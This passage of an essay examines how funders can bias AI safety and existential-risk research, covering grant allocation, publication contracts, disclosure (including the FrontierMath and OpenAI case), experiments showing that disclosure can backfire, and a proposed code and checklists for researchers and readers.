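The donor's weights can greatly affect how much money each group of recommenders directs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the three recommenders on its Freedom Track and the three on its Fairness Track to direct $2 million to $4 million per track in 2025. The Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, 41% of the total, and the Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million. Recommenders often supported applications from outside their own track, so the gap doesn't show that Tallinn preferred freedom projects to fairness projects. But a researcher who appealed mainly to the Fairness recommenders was competing for a much smaller sum.

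Recommenders also have little time. The 2026 rules require them to skim, but not fully evaluate, every application that has won an early Speculation Grant. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Hurried judges will probably favour people whose work they already know, which weakens the protection for outsiders. Mowshowitz had worried that effective altruism as a whole was becoming an "insider-biased system" (Mowshowitz, *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*).

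The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers a partial remedy for dependence on Tallinn. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations for funding beyond what he was giving, so that other donors could use the recommenders' work. Those donors would depend less on Tallinn's budget, but they would still be relying on recommenders he chose.

### Contracts

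A contract can protect a researcher after the funder has chosen her. The most important term is the right to publish whatever she finds. A funder may reasonably ask to see a paper early and comment on it, but publication should not require the funder's approval.

A funder can delay publication if the research contract requires its consent. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, studied thyroid drugs under a contract that required written consent to publish from the maker of Synthroid, a leading brand. She found that cheaper versions worked as well. In early 1995 she withdrew her paper, which the medical journal *JAMA* had already accepted, because the company threatened legal action. The paper appeared in 1997.

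Terms that gave the funder control over publication were common in drug research. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined the protocols for 44 company-initiated trials in Denmark from the mid-1990s. In 40 of them the company had some control over publication, and in half it owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers mentioned these restrictions. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of existential-risk funders' contracts, so the public can't tell how often they include such terms.

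The Survival and Flourishing Fund normally requires grantees to release their intellectual property under open licences, with exceptions for things like tamper-detecting hardware that openness might weaken. This stops anyone from restricting access to the software or the text of a paper, but it doesn't require grantees to write up disappointing results.

In biosecurity research, a sound result may still be dangerous to publish. The contract should name who decides whether to publish, require that the funder's staff be a minority of those decision-makers, and give the researcher a way to appeal. Otherwise a funder could cite safety to suppress a result it dislikes.

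Long grants also protect independence, since a researcher in the first year of a five-year grant has less reason to worry about renewal. thezvi argues that repeatedly having to justify one's work has a "severe warping effect" on it, and recommends unconditional grants to people with a good record. Anonymous backers fund his own blog this way, and he says they never try to influence him. The arrangement may well leave him free, but his readers can't verify that.

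An exit grant temporarily supports a researcher after a funder decides to end its funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives about two years of reduced funding to scientists whose appointments it does not renew. This may be one reason its scientists change research direction more often than those with NIH grants. When Open Philanthropy ended its criminal justice programme in 2021, it gave $50 million to a new organisation, Just Impact, to carry on the work.

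The length of an exit grant should depend on how long it would take to find new money. A research group that needs 18 months to replace a funder and gets a six-month exit grant must still get through a year without that funding. An exit grant does little to protect a critic unless the contract guarantees it in advance, because the funder could otherwise refuse it to grantees who criticized it.

Funders can also push grantees to find other supporters before they need them. About $9.7 million of SFF's 2025 recommendations, or 28%, were matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other people donate too. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the pledge made up $1.39 million of the $1.61 million total. This can reduce dependence on one donor, but it favours groups that are good at raising money, and a researcher with an unpopular argument may find no other donors.

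### Disclosure and the FrontierMath case

Disclosure lets readers take a funder's interests into account. Hong and colleagues set a good example in their 2026 paper on the laboratory trial of chatbots by disclosing that two of the funders had representatives on the board that authorised publication. Readers would not have guessed this, and the more reassuring statement that "the funders had no role in this study" would have been untrue.

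The problems with late disclosure became clear in January 2025 with FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, had published the test in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not add a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support until around then.

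In January a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that the group should have been more open. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Carina Hong, a mathematician at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

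Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. The harm was that readers could not judge the 25% score when it mattered, and mathematicians could not decide whether to help on those terms.

As a partial remedy, Epoch held back the solutions to 50 problems so that it could compare scores on those with scores on the rest. This check doesn't require trusting the company, but 50 problems is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 25% could easily score from 13% to 37% on them by chance, so the comparison would detect only a large advantage.

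FrontierMath also shows that a funder can provide or receive access as well as money. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers that cite large AI models. Papers that acknowledged free computing credits from companies were less likely to use models that anyone can download, and results from other models are harder for outsiders to check. The study can't show that the credits caused this, because scientists who already preferred a company's model may have been more likely to apply for them.

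In the same study, 44% of papers had no funding section or acknowledgement. Trišović and Sivaloganathan also had to put Google and Open Philanthropy in a single category of "private" funders, although a company and a philanthropist worried about existential risk could bias research in different ways.

Even an accurate acknowledgement can hide the original donor. For example, SFF's 2025 recommendation for the Oxford China Policy Lab listed the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as the charity that would receive the money. If the lab's papers named only that charity, few readers would connect them with Tallinn.

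Campaign groups can hide their donors more completely. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* describes Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to political committees. The group spends on elections rather than research, and this arrangement is legal and common. But its secrecy is awkward because it also campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent.

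Funders could also disclose more about their reasons. In the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a speaker complains that staff at "CG", apparently Coefficient Giving, have completely stopped publishing their ideas. This is an overstatement, because the organisation publicly explained its plans for AI and biosecurity in 2026. But grantees can argue more easily with a detailed essay than with a list of plans, and an essay leaves them with less need to guess what the funder wants to hear.

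### How disclosure can backfire

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in a 2005 experiment with jars of coins. Some participants estimated how much money was in each jar after a brief look from a distance. Others examined the jars closely and advised the estimators. The researchers paid some advisers for making the estimates accurate and others for making them high.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their partner did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when the partner did. Partners who knew discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them with worse estimates and the advisers with more money.

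In further experiments, published in 2011, the three researchers found that some advisers exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice, and others because they felt biased advice was more acceptable once the recipient had been warned. A scientist who has declared her funding might similarly feel free to write a more one-sided conclusion.

These were games with strangers, so the results may not apply to scientists, who have reputations to protect and methods that others can inspect. Disclosure can also prevent conflicts of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it.

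Doctors and peer reviewers don't seem to discount research by the right amount for conflicts of interest either. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were much less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for the trial than if NIH had, and they marked down rigorous company trials about as much as weak ones. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) found the opposite problem at a medical journal, where telling peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference to their ratings of the papers.

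Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice next to it. This suggests that readers of existential-risk research will learn more from a second study with different funding than from fuller disclosure of the first study's funding.

### A proposed code for AI safety research

Navaie, whose check of ten alignment papers found no independent verification in any of them, has proposed a code that would combine several of these safeguards. He calls it the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment. It has eight principles:

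| Principle | What researchers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Register plans in advance and release code, data and models unless there is a documented reason not to |
| Full reporting | Publish failures, and disclose funding, conflicts of interest and special access |
| Proportionate claims | Match the strength of each claim to the evidence |
| Independent verification | Get an outside team to try to break any major safety claim |
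| Care of materials | Keep datasets and models in stable, citable versions |
| Organised scepticism | Publish critical reviews alongside the paper |
| Uncertainty | Keep an up-to-date list of assumptions and unknowns |
| Epistemic hygiene | Label speculation clearly and have people argue the other side |

A reviewer would give a paper 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the eight principles, and the requirements would rise with the stakes. An exploratory essay would need little more than clear labels, a short list of unknowns and a declaration of interests, while research that supports a government decision would have to meet all eight.

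Under the rule on special access, Epoch would have had to disclose what OpenAI could see of FrontierMath that an outside team could not. But Epoch had signed a contract that prevented this, so such a code helps only if researchers insist on it before they sign.

Navaie also proposes that a committee decide how to release dangerous results. Researchers could publish everything, remove sensitive details, share material only with approved outsiders, or delay release. The committee would include a safety reviewer with no connection to the study. Its members would sign a public record of the decision and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Anyone who objected could get a second review, with at least half of the committee replaced. This would be a clear improvement on the chatbot studies where readers were told only that the worrying evidence was too dangerous to share.

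To stop researchers from complying only superficially, Navaie suggests spot audits, independent checks of papers chosen by lottery, and a public channel for corrections. The lottery is a particularly good idea because authors who don't know which papers will be checked have a reason to be careful with all of them.

There is still little evidence for the code. In a trial on eight alignment papers, scorers agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This shows that people can apply the scoring consistently, but not that papers with higher scores are more often right. The proposal also has unresolved problems. Navaie's scoring table replaces "epistemic hygiene" with "decision relevance", which asks authors to explain what their findings do and do not imply for decisions. A paper's stakes can also change after publication, as happened with the classroom exercise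 on chatbots, which looked exploratory until policy papers began to cite it.

Cost may be the largest obstacle. Someone has to pay the outside team that tries to refute a result, and in AI safety that will often be the funder of the original study. The code would make it harder for such a funder to bias findings, but it doesn't cover the choice of topics, so a field could follow all eight principles and still study only the questions that interest its donors.

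### Two checklists

For a researcher offered a grant:

- Would you have proposed this project if the call had not existed? If not, what will you stop doing?
- Does the contract let you publish any result, with a fixed limit on how long the funder can delay you?
- If a result might be dangerous to publish, who decides, and how can you appeal?
- Can you tell collaborators about the funder, and about its access to your data, from the first day?
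- How long would it take to replace the money, and does the contract guarantee an exit grant for that long?
- Can you speak to a former grantee whose findings disappointed the funder?

For a reader of the resulting paper:

- Who originally gave the money, and did it pass through another charity?
- Could the funder change the design, see the data early or stop publication?
- Did the authors choose their main measure before they saw the results?
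- Does the study include the comparison that a sceptic would have asked for?
- Has a team with different funding studied the same question, and what did it find?
- Would you trust the methods if the result had gone the other way?
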